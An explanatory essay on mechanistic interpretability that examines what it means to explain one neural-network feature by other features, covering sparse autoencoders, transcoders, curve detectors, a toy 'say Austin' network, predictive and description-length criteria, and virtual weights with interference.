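# What it means to explain a neural feature in terms of other features

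## What is a feature, and why explain it by other features?

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Programmers don't write the steps of that computation. Instead, a training process adjusts the network's parameters, often billions of them, until the outputs are good enough, so researchers have to examine the trained network to find out what the parameters do. They usually split the network's internal activity into parts, called features, and describe them one at a time. For example, a feature in an image classifier may be active when the picture contains a curved line, and a feature in a language model may be active on text in Arabic script.

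Most descriptions of a feature refer to the inputs that activate it or the outputs it makes more likely, both of which lie outside the network. A feature deep inside a network often has little direct contact with either. Instead, other features activate it, and it acts on other features. In a 2024 research agenda, Lee Sharkey of Apollo Research proposed describing features by these interactions and sketched a procedure for doing so automatically across a whole network. The whole procedure depends on one instruction, "Explain feature X in terms of features Y", which Sharkey admitted leaves a lot undefined.

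### Neurons and features

A neural network consists of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the activations of earlier layers. A neuron is one position in such a list. In the simplest case, the neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This last operation, max(0, z), is called ReLU. Current language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are blocks of ordinary neurons. Both kinds of layer add their output to a running total called the residual stream, and every later layer takes its input from that total.

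Many neurons have no single meaning, even though they look like the obvious parts of a network to describe. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and calls such neurons polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are hard to label and much harder to explain in terms of one another. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can examine separately.

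Superposition is the leading explanation for why this happens. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature has its own combination of neurons and the features are rarely active together, so that the overlap seldom matters. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a fairly clean car detector in one layer, but in the next layer the car information was spread over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

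If that account is right, the meaningful unit is a direction (a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer), and a single neuron is a special case. But researchers have never settled on one meaning of "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four (a neuron, a linear direction, an element of a learned dictionary, a node in a circuit) and names the dictionary element as the dominant current sense. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that the field still lacks a satisfying formal definition. A working definition is enough to pose the problem of explanation. A feature is a direction or unit in a network's internal activity that one treats as a single variable, with an activation on each input. The target feature is the one to be explained, and the source features are the ones used to explain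 it.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Researchers now find most features by training a second, much smaller network on the activity of the first. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder. Given the vector $x$ of a layer's activations on some piece of text, it rebuilds $x$ as a sum of a few directions out of a large stock:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, and $f_i(x)$ is the feature's activation, which comes from

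$$f_i(x) = \max\big(0,\; e_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big).$$

Feature $i$ reads from the direction $e_i$, its encoder vector, and writes to the direction $d_i$, its decoder vector. The two directions can differ. Training penalises the reconstruction error and the sum of the activations. The second penalty pushes most activations to zero on any given input. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

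Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion samples of the MLP's activity, and based most of their analysis on a dictionary with 4,096. One feature in that dictionary is active on Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model processes), but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5. No neuron matches this feature, and the one whose activity correlates best with it responds to a mixture of languages other than English.

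The result carried over to a much larger model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) compares 100 random features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons. Claude 3 Opus wrote an explanation of each and used it to predict activations on unseen text. By this measure, the features were significantly more interpretable on average. This is good evidence that dictionary features are better units than neurons, but weaker evidence that they are the network's own units, because reconstructing the network's activity from them loses a good deal of information. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activity in GPT-4 with its reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

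A sparse autoencoder also decomposes only the activity at one point in the network and doesn't show how the network computed it, which is a serious gap when explaining one feature by another. Transcoders narrow this gap. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), autoencoders reconstruct activations while transcoders imitate what an MLP does. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and reproduces its output, using only a few active features at a time, like an autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature has a separate decoder vector for its own layer and for every later one. With transcoder features, one can use the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector to calculate the virtual weight, which is how strongly the source is connected to the target.

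### Labels, and what they leave out

Each feature in a dictionary has an index number but no name. To name a feature, researchers collect the passages on which its activation is highest, and a person or a language model writes a short description, called a label, of what the passages have in common. Researchers can then test the label by using it to predict the feature's activation on new text.

This works about as well as it could for the Arabic feature. Bricken and colleagues also found that the feature raises the probability of Arabic characters in the output, and that ablating it (setting its activation to zero) made the model's predictions of Arabic text worse. So the inputs and outputs suggest the same label. But the model has only one layer, so the feature's effect on the output is nearly linear and doesn't pass through a later MLP.

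In deeper models, a feature's input meaning and output meaning often differ. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, describe a feature that is active on words to do with cats and, when amplified, promotes words like "cute" and "lovely". Calling it a "cat feature" or a "cute feature" would be accurate but incomplete. They built an automated system that writes an input label and an output label for each feature, and ran it on dictionaries for five layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Among the features for which both labels were reliable, 70.7% had input and output meanings that were not equivalent. I would not treat that figure as precise, because language models wrote the labels and did most of the judging. When a second model regraded the descriptions of how input and output connect, it agreed with the first on 80.4% of pass-or-fail decisions. Still, the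 true figure would have to be much lower for such mismatches to be rare.

One remedy is to describe a feature by both its inputs and its outputs. *Circuit Insights* (2025) does this with the tokens that activate a feature and the tokens that it promotes or suppresses. The output lists are noisy enough that the prompt includes an instruction to ignore them where they make no sense. Some of this noise may come from the logit lens, the common way to get such a list. It multiplies a feature's direction by the matrix that turns the residual stream into scores for output words. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, this measures only the direct effect on the output. If a middle-layer feature only switches on another feature two layers later, its direct effect on the output words is close to random, and its list of promoted words will look like junk even though the feature has a definite function.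 Sharkey's agenda makes the general point that some features are hard to describe fully, or at all, by input or output, and can only be adequately described by other hidden features.

### The curve detectors

The standard example of what such a description can add comes from vision, and predates the use of sparse autoencoders to find features in language models. An early layer of InceptionV1 contains a family of neurons that respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to curves in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. *Curve Detectors*, the first of two articles about these neurons, describes their behaviour and reports no meaningful secondary function, since the edges and angles that activate them weakly look like imperfect curves. Olah and colleagues add that when an image that activates one detector is rotated, that detector gradually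 stops responding and its neighbour in the family starts. This evidence would have strongly supported a label such as "curve, open to the upper left".

The second article, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021), examined how the network builds the detectors. Olah and colleagues had already described the main pattern, in which the detectors get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors in earlier layers. The connection between an early detector and a later one is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, which the layer applies at every position in the image. When the two detectors have similar orientations, the grid has strong positive weights in the shape of the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later detector's activation therefore increases when the early detector finds a matching piece of curve at any point along that shape. When the two have opposite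 orientations, the weights along the curve are negative, so curves that bend the other way inhibit the later detector.

Images that activate a curve detector would not show that curves of the wrong orientation inhibit it. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the detector outputs zero for a wrongly oriented curve, just as it does for a blank wall. The difference is visible in the weights, or in an image that contains curves of both the right and wrong orientation.

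Cammarata and colleagues then set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following the algorithm they had identified, and its curve neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. Few explanations of a feature have passed such a hard test, but this one has limits. Olah and colleagues mention a long tail of smaller connections whose role they did not understand, and their weight diagrams leave out one nonlinearity between the layers. The explanation also used neurons as its units, in a part of the network where neurons happen to be fairly easy to interpret. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same early layers and found that at least some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent interpretable features, so the neuron-level account had missed some of them.

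The lesson about inhibition still matters, even though the method has fallen out of use. *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds*, a vision science abstract, disputes accounts in which a rabbit detector simply adds up legs, ears and eyes, and emphasizes what suppresses a feature as well as what excites it.

### Sharkey's procedure

Sharkey saw the curve study as an early, incomplete example of what he called deep description. The study explained curve detectors in terms of earlier features, but it did not redescribe those earlier features in terms of the curves they help form. His procedure would do both for every layer, then repeat the process.

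Layer 0 is the input data and layer L is the output. The forward loop explains the features of each layer by those of every earlier layer. It starts with the data, giving every feature an ordinary label based on the inputs that activate it, and then explains later features by those of layer 1, layer 2 and so on. The backward loop explains the features of each layer by their effects on every later layer, starting with effects on the output and then working back through earlier layers. With L = 3, each loop covers six pairs of layers. The iterative loop repeats both loops R times, which is supposed to add depth to the explanations. In the second round, for example, the description of a curve detector can build on the first round's descriptions of its sources, and theirs can build on its description.

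Some familiar methods are parts of this scheme. Collecting activating examples is the forward loop with layer 0 as the source. The logit lens is the backward loop with layer L. The curve study is one forward step between hidden layers, in the first round only.

Sharkey suggested three ways to explain X in terms of Y. One could start from the examples on which X is most active; if Y is a hidden layer, that presumably means looking at which of its features are active on those examples. One could study the weights that connect Y to X, predict which activations of Y would make X active, and test the prediction. Or one could predict the outcome of interventions, in which a researcher changes one feature's activation and observes another feature. For this third approach, Sharkey mentioned causal scrubbing, which replaces activations to test hypotheses about the connections between parts of a network.

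He offered these as forms that one step might take, but they provide different information. Activating examples show what tends to be present when X is active. Weights show how X would respond to certain inputs, including inputs that never occur. An intervention shows how X changes when we change something else. Two researchers could therefore follow the procedure faithfully and identify different sources for the same feature.

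*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published a year later with Sharkey as lead author, adds some detail. Sharkey and colleagues want a description to cover both what activates a component and what happens afterwards, and either part can refer to other hidden components. The criticism of activating examples is stronger here than in the agenda. In one study they cite, people gave the same direction in the language model BERT dramatically different meanings depending on which dataset the examples came from. Other work found plausible-looking explanations for arbitrarily chosen directions. They conclude that examples give correlations and that causal claims need other methods. Of the methods they describe, path patching comes closest to explaining X in terms of Y, because it replaces an activation along only one connection and so isolates one component's effect on another. They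 also mention, as a future possibility, a logit lens that projects onto later hidden features instead of output words.

Like the agenda before it, the review treats every description of a component as a hypothesis and judges it by whether it predicts the network's behaviour, such as how ablating the component affects others. Its rule for conflicts is more doubtful. The review counts the hypothesis as refuted if two methods yield different descriptions of a component, but the cat feature has different descriptions at its two ends and neither is wrong. Disagreement refutes a description only if both methods were used to answer the same question, and the review lists methods without specifying which question an explanation of X by Y has to answer.

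### A toy network

In a real model nobody knows the right answer in advance, which makes it hard to see where a definition of explanation goes wrong. A small invented network helps. Its target feature is "say Austin": when active, it makes "Austin" more likely as the next word. Its activation is

$$T = \max(0,\; 2A + 2B + 3D - 3).$$

Every source feature is either on (1) or off (0). A is "Texas" and B is "capital". Either one alone brings the sum to −1, so the target is 0. Together they bring the sum to 1. D is a feature for recipes. It has the largest weight of the three, though this has nothing to do with Austin, and it alone brings the sum to exactly 0.

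Two more features, C and E, do not appear in the formula. C is "Dallas", and it acts on the target only by activating A. E is "question about a US state's capital", and it has no direct or indirect connection to the target.

| Input | A "Texas" | B "capital" | C "Dallas" | D recipe | E question about a US state's capital | 2A + 2B + 3D − 3 | Target "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
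| A question on the capital of the state that Dallas is in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A remark on Dallas | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| The capital of France | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| A recipe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A label based on the text that activates the target would be something like "questions about the capital of Texas", and one based on its output would be "Austin". Both are correct, but neither shows that the network needs "Texas" and "capital" together, that "Dallas" affects the target only through "Texas", or that a recipe feature has a strong connection to the target.

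## Is it enough that other features predict the feature?

The simplest way to fill in Sharkey's instruction is to define explanation statistically, so that features Y explain feature X if one can work out X's activation from theirs. Testing this requires only a record of activations, so it works for any network and any dictionary. But the definition also allows plainly wrong explanations, such as explaining "say Austin" only by a feature that has no connection to it.

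### What a definition has to fix

Any definition of "explain X in terms of Y" must specify which features can be sources, such as all the features in earlier layers, the features of a single layer, or a few chosen from these. It must also specify how to combine the sources, because a weighted sum can't express everything that a logical formula can. Finally, it must specify the inputs used to check the explanation and the maximum error allowed.

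The right limit on error depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that someone who wants to monitor or steer a model roughly can accept a coarser explanation than someone who has to guarantee how a critical system will behave. They add that how to measure error is also a choice. A rough guess in the online discussion under *sparsify a mechanistic interpretability research agenda* is that checking a model for deception might require explaining only 0.0001% of the network, while methods that still work after developers train a model against them might require more than 99.99%.

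### The predictive definition

Let $T(x)$ be the target's activation on input $x$, let $s(x)$ be the activations of the chosen sources, and let $g$ be a rule that turns source activations into a prediction. Over inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$, on which the target's mean activation is $\bar T$, the share of the target's variance that the rule accounts for is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \big(T(x_i) - g(s(x_i))\big)^2}{\sum_i \big(T(x_i) - \bar T\big)^2}.$$

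An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the rule does no better than always guessing the mean. On the predictive definition, the sources explain the target if some allowed rule reaches $R^2 \ge 1 - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. Researchers use a version of this definition when they have a language model predict a feature's activations from its label, which serves as the rule.

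In the toy network, the target is active on one of the four inputs, so its mean is 1/4 and the denominator of $R^2$ is 3/4. Feature E, "question about a US state's capital", is active on exactly the same input, so the rule $T = E$ has an $R^2$ of 1. But E doesn't appear in the formula for the target, and switching it off would not change the target.

"Texas" (A) does appear in the formula. The target is active on half of the inputs that contain it, so the best rule predicts 1/2 when A is on and 0 otherwise, which gives an $R^2$ of 1/3. "Dallas" (C) is active on the same inputs as A, so it also gets 1/3, and the two are indistinguishable on these data. The recipe feature (D) gets 1/9 because the target is never active on a recipe. D's activity therefore predicts that the target is off, even though D's weight in the formula is positive.

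How well other features predict the feature also depends on the kind of rule used to combine them. "Texas" and "capital" together account for 2/3 of the variance with a weighted sum, and for all of it with the rule "active if both are on". The same is true of "Dallas" and "capital".

E predicts the target because both depend on the wording of the question. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate such common causes with ice cream sales, which are higher on days with more shark attacks. Hot weather or crowded beaches may account for both. In what they call a statistically relevant explanation, X explains Y if the probability of Y given X differs from the probability of Y overall. This is a weaker requirement than a high $R^2$, and all five features in the toy network meet it.

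More varied data would help. A question on the capital of Ohio activates E and "capital" but not "Texas", so the target stays at 0. Adding this question to the four inputs lowers E's score from 1 to 0.375. A question on the capital of Texas that doesn't mention Dallas separates A from C. But a real dictionary has at least thousands of features, and one of them may be active only on questions about the capital of Texas, because it reads from "Texas" and "capital" as the target does. Such a feature would match the target on any text, even if the network used it for something unrelated.

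Still, a serious argument for trusting prediction comes from philosophers of science, who have long held that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were far from true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi extend this to neural networks, arguing that if an explanation predicts the activations in each layer very well, it would be a strange coincidence if the explanation were badly wrong. But they also require the activations to respond to causal interventions in the way that representations should. The toy network shows why they need this condition, since the common cause accounts for E's success without any coincidence.

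The predictive definition is good enough for someone who only wants to know when "say Austin" will be active on inputs like the ones already collected, because they can watch E instead.

The share of variance explained is also a useful check on claims about what a group of features covers. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) measures how well features explain a layer's whole activity vector at the last position of a sentence, where the task is to complete the sentence with the right one of two names. The full dictionary explains 99.7% of the variance, and the ten features with the largest activations explain 84%. Fifteen features picked because they respond selectively to names explain only 30.7%. This suggests that choosing features because their labels fit the task can leave more than two thirds of the variance unexplained.

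### Copies from the layer before

Even if we exclude features like E, the best predictor of a target is often nearly the same feature one layer earlier. The residual stream is a running total, so neighbouring layers share much of their activity. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trained a single sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer. In larger models, activity at adjacent layers was more similar and features were more often active at several layers.

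The number of copies found depends on how strictly one counts them. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that most features in the residual stream stay relatively unchanged across layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counts a feature as passed on only if its correlation with some feature in the next layer is at least 0.95. By that standard, more than half of the features appear or disappear at each layer, and the fraction rises to 80% in later layers.

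These results conflict less than they seem to. With one source and a straight-line rule, $R^2$ is the square of the correlation, so a feature that just meets the 0.95 threshold accounts for 90% of its successor's variance. A feature whose closest predecessor has a correlation of 0.9 would count as new, yet that predecessor accounts for 81% of its variance and would be a complete explanation under a definition that allows 20% error.

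Unlike E, a copy may well be a real cause. The later feature can be active simply because the residual stream carried the earlier one forward. In that case the explanation is true, but we still have to explain why the feature was active one layer earlier.

One could trace the copies back to the layer where the feature first appears and explain it there. This seems sensible, but someone still has to decide what counts as the same feature. Excluding any source whose correlation with the target is too high is riskier, because it would remove not only the copies and E but also a genuine cause if it were the only one. It would also leave "Dallas" and "capital" in place.

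### Logical formulas as the rule

A weighted sum of a thousand features may predict a target feature well without helping a reader understand it. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, restricted their explanations to short logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They built these formulas from concepts that people had marked in images, not from features of the network, but one can build the same kind of formula from features.

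They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they counted as "on" only the image positions with the highest 0.5% of activations. Each of 1,105 concepts had its own mask, which showed where in the images it was present. The score was the overlap between neuron and formula, known as intersection over union:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{positions where both are on}}{\text{positions where at least one is on}}.$$

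There are far too many formulas to try every one, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It starts from single concepts. At each step, it extends the ten best formulas so far by one concept, using AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten best results.

Longer formulas fitted better, with the mean IoU rising from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", but a longer formula described it as responding to sports fields in general, apart from football fields, and raised its score from 0.05 to 0.17. Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas of 128 random neurons and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% were active for at least some unrelated ones.

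An IoU of 0.099 is still low. It means that the neuron and its formula are both on at only about a tenth of the positions where either is on. Mu and Andreas suggest noisy activations and missing concepts among the possible reasons. One neuron received the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and on inspection it seemed to detect vertical rails, for which the data had no label. All three things in the formula tend to have rails. This is the common-cause problem again, and it arose because the list of sources did not include vertical rails.

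They also used the formulas to build crude adversarial examples, inserting words or image patches to target particular neurons, and the models' outputs changed in predictable ways. This is stronger evidence for the formulas than the overlap scores are, because it shows that the formulas did more than match recorded activations, at least for some neurons.

Most later work has improved the search or the list of concepts. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) fits a separate formula to each range of activation, so that weaker activations count too. *CoSy* (2024) points out that the original method needs images with concept masks and applies mainly to convolutional neurons. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) depends less on a fixed list of concepts.

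*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) gave the first algorithm that is certain to find the formula with the highest IoU, within the usual limits on its form. When concepts overlapped, 10–40% of the formulas from earlier beam searches were not optimal. That matters to anyone who interprets the exact wording of a formula. It doesn't affect the toy network's problem, because E has an IoU of 1 with the target and is therefore already optimal.

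*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to Sharkey's instruction. Its source features were found by a sparse autoencoder. In an attention head, one of several parallel parts of an attention layer, the features at the current token and at an earlier one determine how much weight the earlier token gets. A typical rule therefore has two source features, one at each token. For example, one target feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, is active when "If" came earlier in the text and the current word is "then".

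For each feature, Friedman and colleagues took the 100 passages with the highest activations and 100 with an activation of zero, and used half of them to test whether the rules could tell the two groups apart. Around 100 rules described a majority of features well, though results were worse in later layers. The test was fairly easy because it left out every passage on which the feature was weakly active.

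Other rules depend on something being absent. One feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://". If the text also contains "twitter", that word draws attention away from "://" and the feature's activation falls. The examples that activate the feature would probably not reveal this, as with the inhibition of curve detectors. When Friedman and colleagues added distracting words to passages, the average activation of first-layer features fell.

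They chose the sources by the attention head's weights and used prediction only to test the result. A feature with no connection to the target could not have entered their rules, however well it predicted the target.

### The trade-off between accuracy and length

A hundred rules for one feature is a lot to read, and Sharkey's agenda judges a description by its length as well as its accuracy. The most accurate description of a network is the network itself, but nobody would accept a list of its weights as an explanation. By this standard, progress means finding a more accurate description of the same length, or a shorter one that is equally accurate.

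The agenda applies this standard to both mathematical and verbal descriptions. A mathematical description is shorter if it splits the network into fewer objects, and a verbal description is shorter if it uses fewer words or concepts. Sharkey says neurons did badly on both measures. Sparse autoencoders reward accuracy through the reconstruction error and brevity through the sparsity penalty. One objection in the discussion of *sparsify a mechanistic interpretability research agenda* is that descriptions that are short and sparse in this sense are still not small in absolute terms.

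At the long end of the trade-off is what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the straightforward explanation of a network's output on an input, which is the full trace of the computation that produced it. For the first input in the toy network, A = 1, B = 1 and D = 0, so the step that computes the target gives 2 + 2 + 0 − 3 = 1, and max(0, 1) = 1. This proves that the target's activation is 1. In a real model, the trace would contain billions of such operations, and each input would need its own trace.

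Their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), distinguishes valid explanations from good ones. A valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability concerns the model itself and not the software around it, refers to real entities inside the model, makes claims that a test could refute, and follows the causal steps from input to result without gaps. The trace meets all these conditions, so it is valid. Whether it is good depends on its "explanatory virtues", the paper's term for properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

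They need such a list because validity alone isn't enough to choose between explanations. In one case they cite, two research groups gave contradictory explanations of how the same model performed an algorithmic task, and both looked valid.

Their virtues come from several traditions in the philosophy of science. Accuracy is the probability of the observed data given the explanation, and fruitfulness is the same for data that nobody had when the explanation was made. Unification is the ability to account for many observations together. Simplicity has three versions: the number of entities in the explanation, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves the balance of accuracy against complexity. Formally, an explanation $H$ is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

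$$\log P(\text{data} \mid H) - k(H),$$

where $k(H)$ is its complexity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi name simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary as the most important virtues of a good explanation. The trace has none of them. It doesn't compress anything or predict anything new, and changing one weight slightly would usually make no difference to the model's performance. It also treats every input separately.

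### What a count in bits shows

An explanation's brevity can be measured precisely in bits. Under the minimum description length principle, the best explanation is the one with the lowest total when the bits needed to write it down are added to the bits needed to correct its mistakes. *Interpretability as Compression* applies this principle to sparse autoencoders because rewarding only reconstruction and sparsity leads to extremely wide dictionaries. Counting active features misses the extra bits needed to identify each one in a wider dictionary. Naming one feature takes 12 bits in a dictionary of 4,096 features and 24 bits in a dictionary of about 16.8 million.

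Suppose the toy network's features belong to a dictionary of 4,096 and the data consist of 4,000 inputs, 1,000 of each kind. Each feature name in a formula takes 12 bits, followed by 2 bits that show whether the formula ends there or continues with AND, OR or AND NOT. The corrections identify the inputs on which the formula is wrong. The few bits needed to state the number of corrections don't matter here. The table also includes two possible copies of the target from an earlier layer.

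| Formula for the target | Share of variance | Bits for the formula | Bits for corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No formula, only a list of the inputs that activate it | 0 | 0 | 3,239 | 3,239 |
| "Texas" | 0.33 | 14 | 1,994 | 2,008 |
| Earlier copy, wrong on 40 inputs | 0.95 | 14 | 319 | 333 |
| "Texas" AND "capital" | 1 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| "Dallas" AND "capital" | 1 | 28 | 0 | 28 |
| Earlier copy, never wrong | 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 |
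| Question about a US state's capital | 1 | 14 | 0 | 14 |

Favoring short explanations rules out the straightforward one, since writing out 4,096 weights at 16 bits each would take 65,536 bits, not counting any activations. It also removes sources that don't improve the prediction. For example, adding "AND NOT recipe" to the formula "Texas AND capital" lengthens it to 42 bits and corrects no mistakes.

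Choosing the explanation with the fewest total bits doesn't exclude copies. An exact copy takes half as many bits as the correct formula. The inexact copy takes more bits only because the correct formula makes no mistakes, which hardly ever happens in a real network. If "Texas AND capital" were wrong on 100 of the 4,000 inputs, its total would be about 700 bits, and the inexact copy would be chosen because its total is 333.

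Common causes do even better. "Dallas AND capital" ties with the correct formula, and E beats both by 14 bits. This generalizes because a target with several causes needs a formula that names each of them, while a feature that happens to track their combined effect needs only one name. So among explanations that predict equally well, preferring short ones tends to favour copies and correlates over the target's actual causes.

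The other virtues don't rule out E either. On these data, E is accurate, simple and easy to test. It is also hard to vary, because we maximise the negative of the table's total, and no edit to E lowers that total. Fruitfulness would count against E once a question about Ohio came up, but it wouldn't count against the same kind of explanation for a feature that responds only to questions about the capital of Texas.

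Ayonrinde and Jaburi's scheme rejects E because it requires a valid explanation to follow the causal steps, a condition that prediction and brevity can't supply. Description length might still be the right standard if applied to the network's mechanism instead of its recorded activations. Sharkey's later work, discussed in a podcast interview with him, AXRP's *41* (2025), goes in this direction with a method that seeks a short description of the network's parameters. No parameter connects E to "say Austin", so a description of the parameters that produce the target would not need to mention E.

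## Can the connections between features explain one of them?

A definition based on connections would exclude E. Under this definition, a target is explained by the sources with the largest weights into it, and those weights come from the trained network, not from recorded activations. The weights between neurons, as in the curve study, can be looked up directly, but the weight between two dictionary features has to be calculated.

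### The virtual weight

A transcoder feature $s$ with activation $a_s$ adds $a_s d_s$ to the residual stream, where $d_s$ is its decoder vector. A target $t$ in a later layer takes the dot product of the residual stream with its encoder vector $e_t$, adds a bias $c_t$ and applies ReLU. Because the residual stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one term per source:

$$e_t \cdot \Big(\sum_s a_s d_s + r\Big) + c_t \;=\; \sum_s a_s\,(d_s \cdot e_t) \;+\; e_t \cdot r + c_t.$$

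Here $r$ is everything in the residual stream that the sources did not write directly, such as the current token's embedding and the output of attention layers. The virtual weight, $V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$, is the fixed number that multiplies each activation $a_s$. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, so each source has several decoder vectors. The virtual weight is then the dot product of the target's encoder vector with the sum of the source's decoder vectors for all layers from the source's own to the last one before the target.

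Suppose the toy network's residual stream has two dimensions, and the target has encoder vector (2, 2) and bias −3. The decoder vectors below then reproduce the formula $2A + 2B + 3D - 3$.

| Source | Decoder vector | Dot product with (2, 2) | Virtual weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "Texas" | (1, 0) | 2 + 0 | 2 |
| B "capital" | (0, 1) | 0 + 2 | 2 |
| C "Dallas" | (−0.5, 0.5) | −1 + 1 | 0 |
| D recipe | (0.7, 0.8) | 1.4 + 1.6 | 3 |
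| E question about a US state's capital | (0.5, −0.5) | 1 − 1 | 0 |

The virtual weight can be computed without data and is the same for every input. It can be negative, so it also shows which features inhibit the target. E correctly gets 0. "Dallas" also gets 0, because it acts on the target only through "Texas". But the recipe feature ranks first, above both features that make the network output "Austin".

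### Interference

The recipe feature's weight is a side effect of superposition. Five features share a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions, so some of them have to overlap. The recipe feature happens to point in nearly the same direction as the target's encoder vector. This does no harm as long as recipes and questions about the capital of Texas occur in separate texts, because the recipe feature alone only brings the sum to 0. Training therefore puts little pressure on the network to remove the overlap. A virtual weight is called interference when, like this one, it plays no part in the network's behaviour on real data because the two features are not active together.

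Real dictionaries offer far more opportunities for it. The largest one that Ameisen and colleagues trained, for the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, has 30 million features, so there are hundreds of trillions of possible pairs. In a smaller 18-layer model, they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the top features on the list were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

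Ignoring small weights would not solve this. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to imitate a known set of connections between 128 features while passing the features through only 16 dimensions. The real weights and the interference weights overlapped in size. In a simpler version, they trained two networks from different random starting points and compared the weights. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. This is evidence that interference comes from how a particular network happens to pack its features, not from the task.

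*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives an example from a trained transformer. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to an output token goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Because "IN" is often active, this weight does affect the output, and it always makes it worse. Turner and colleagues count such harmful weights as interference, along with the irrelevant ones.

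Although the interfering connection exists, I think whether it belongs in the explanation depends on which inputs the explanation has to cover. The recipe feature is irrelevant to why the network normally says "Austin", but it matters if we want to explain how the network could be made to say it wrongly. A recipe from the capital of France would activate both D and B in the toy network. The sum would be 2 + 3 − 3 = 2, making "say Austin" twice as active as on the question about Texas. Anyone trying to fool the network would want to know that, and Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples. They think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore interference, but they aren't fully convinced and ask for serious scrutiny of the claim.

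### Attention and normalisation

Even without interference, a virtual weight describes only the direct path from a source to a target through the residual stream. Ameisen and colleagues also distinguish paths through attention heads, which copy the source's output from one token to another, and paths through other features. Following the weights step by step can account for paths through other features, but paths through attention are harder to account for.

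In a real question about Texas, the features "Texas" and "capital" would probably be active at different words, and attention would have to bring them together at the end of the sentence. An attention head multiplies what it copies by a fixed matrix and by the share of the later token's attention that goes to the earlier one. This share depends on the whole text. Suppose the matrix changes nothing and "Texas" reaches the target with a share of $p$. The effective weight of "Texas" is then $2p$. With $p = 1$, the target's activation is 1 as before, but with $p = 0.5$, the sum is 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 and the target is off.

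Normalisation has a similar effect. Most transformers divide the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before a layer reads it. If unrelated features make this divisor a third larger, the joint contribution of "Texas" and "capital" falls from 4 to 3, and the target is again off even though the virtual weights haven't changed.

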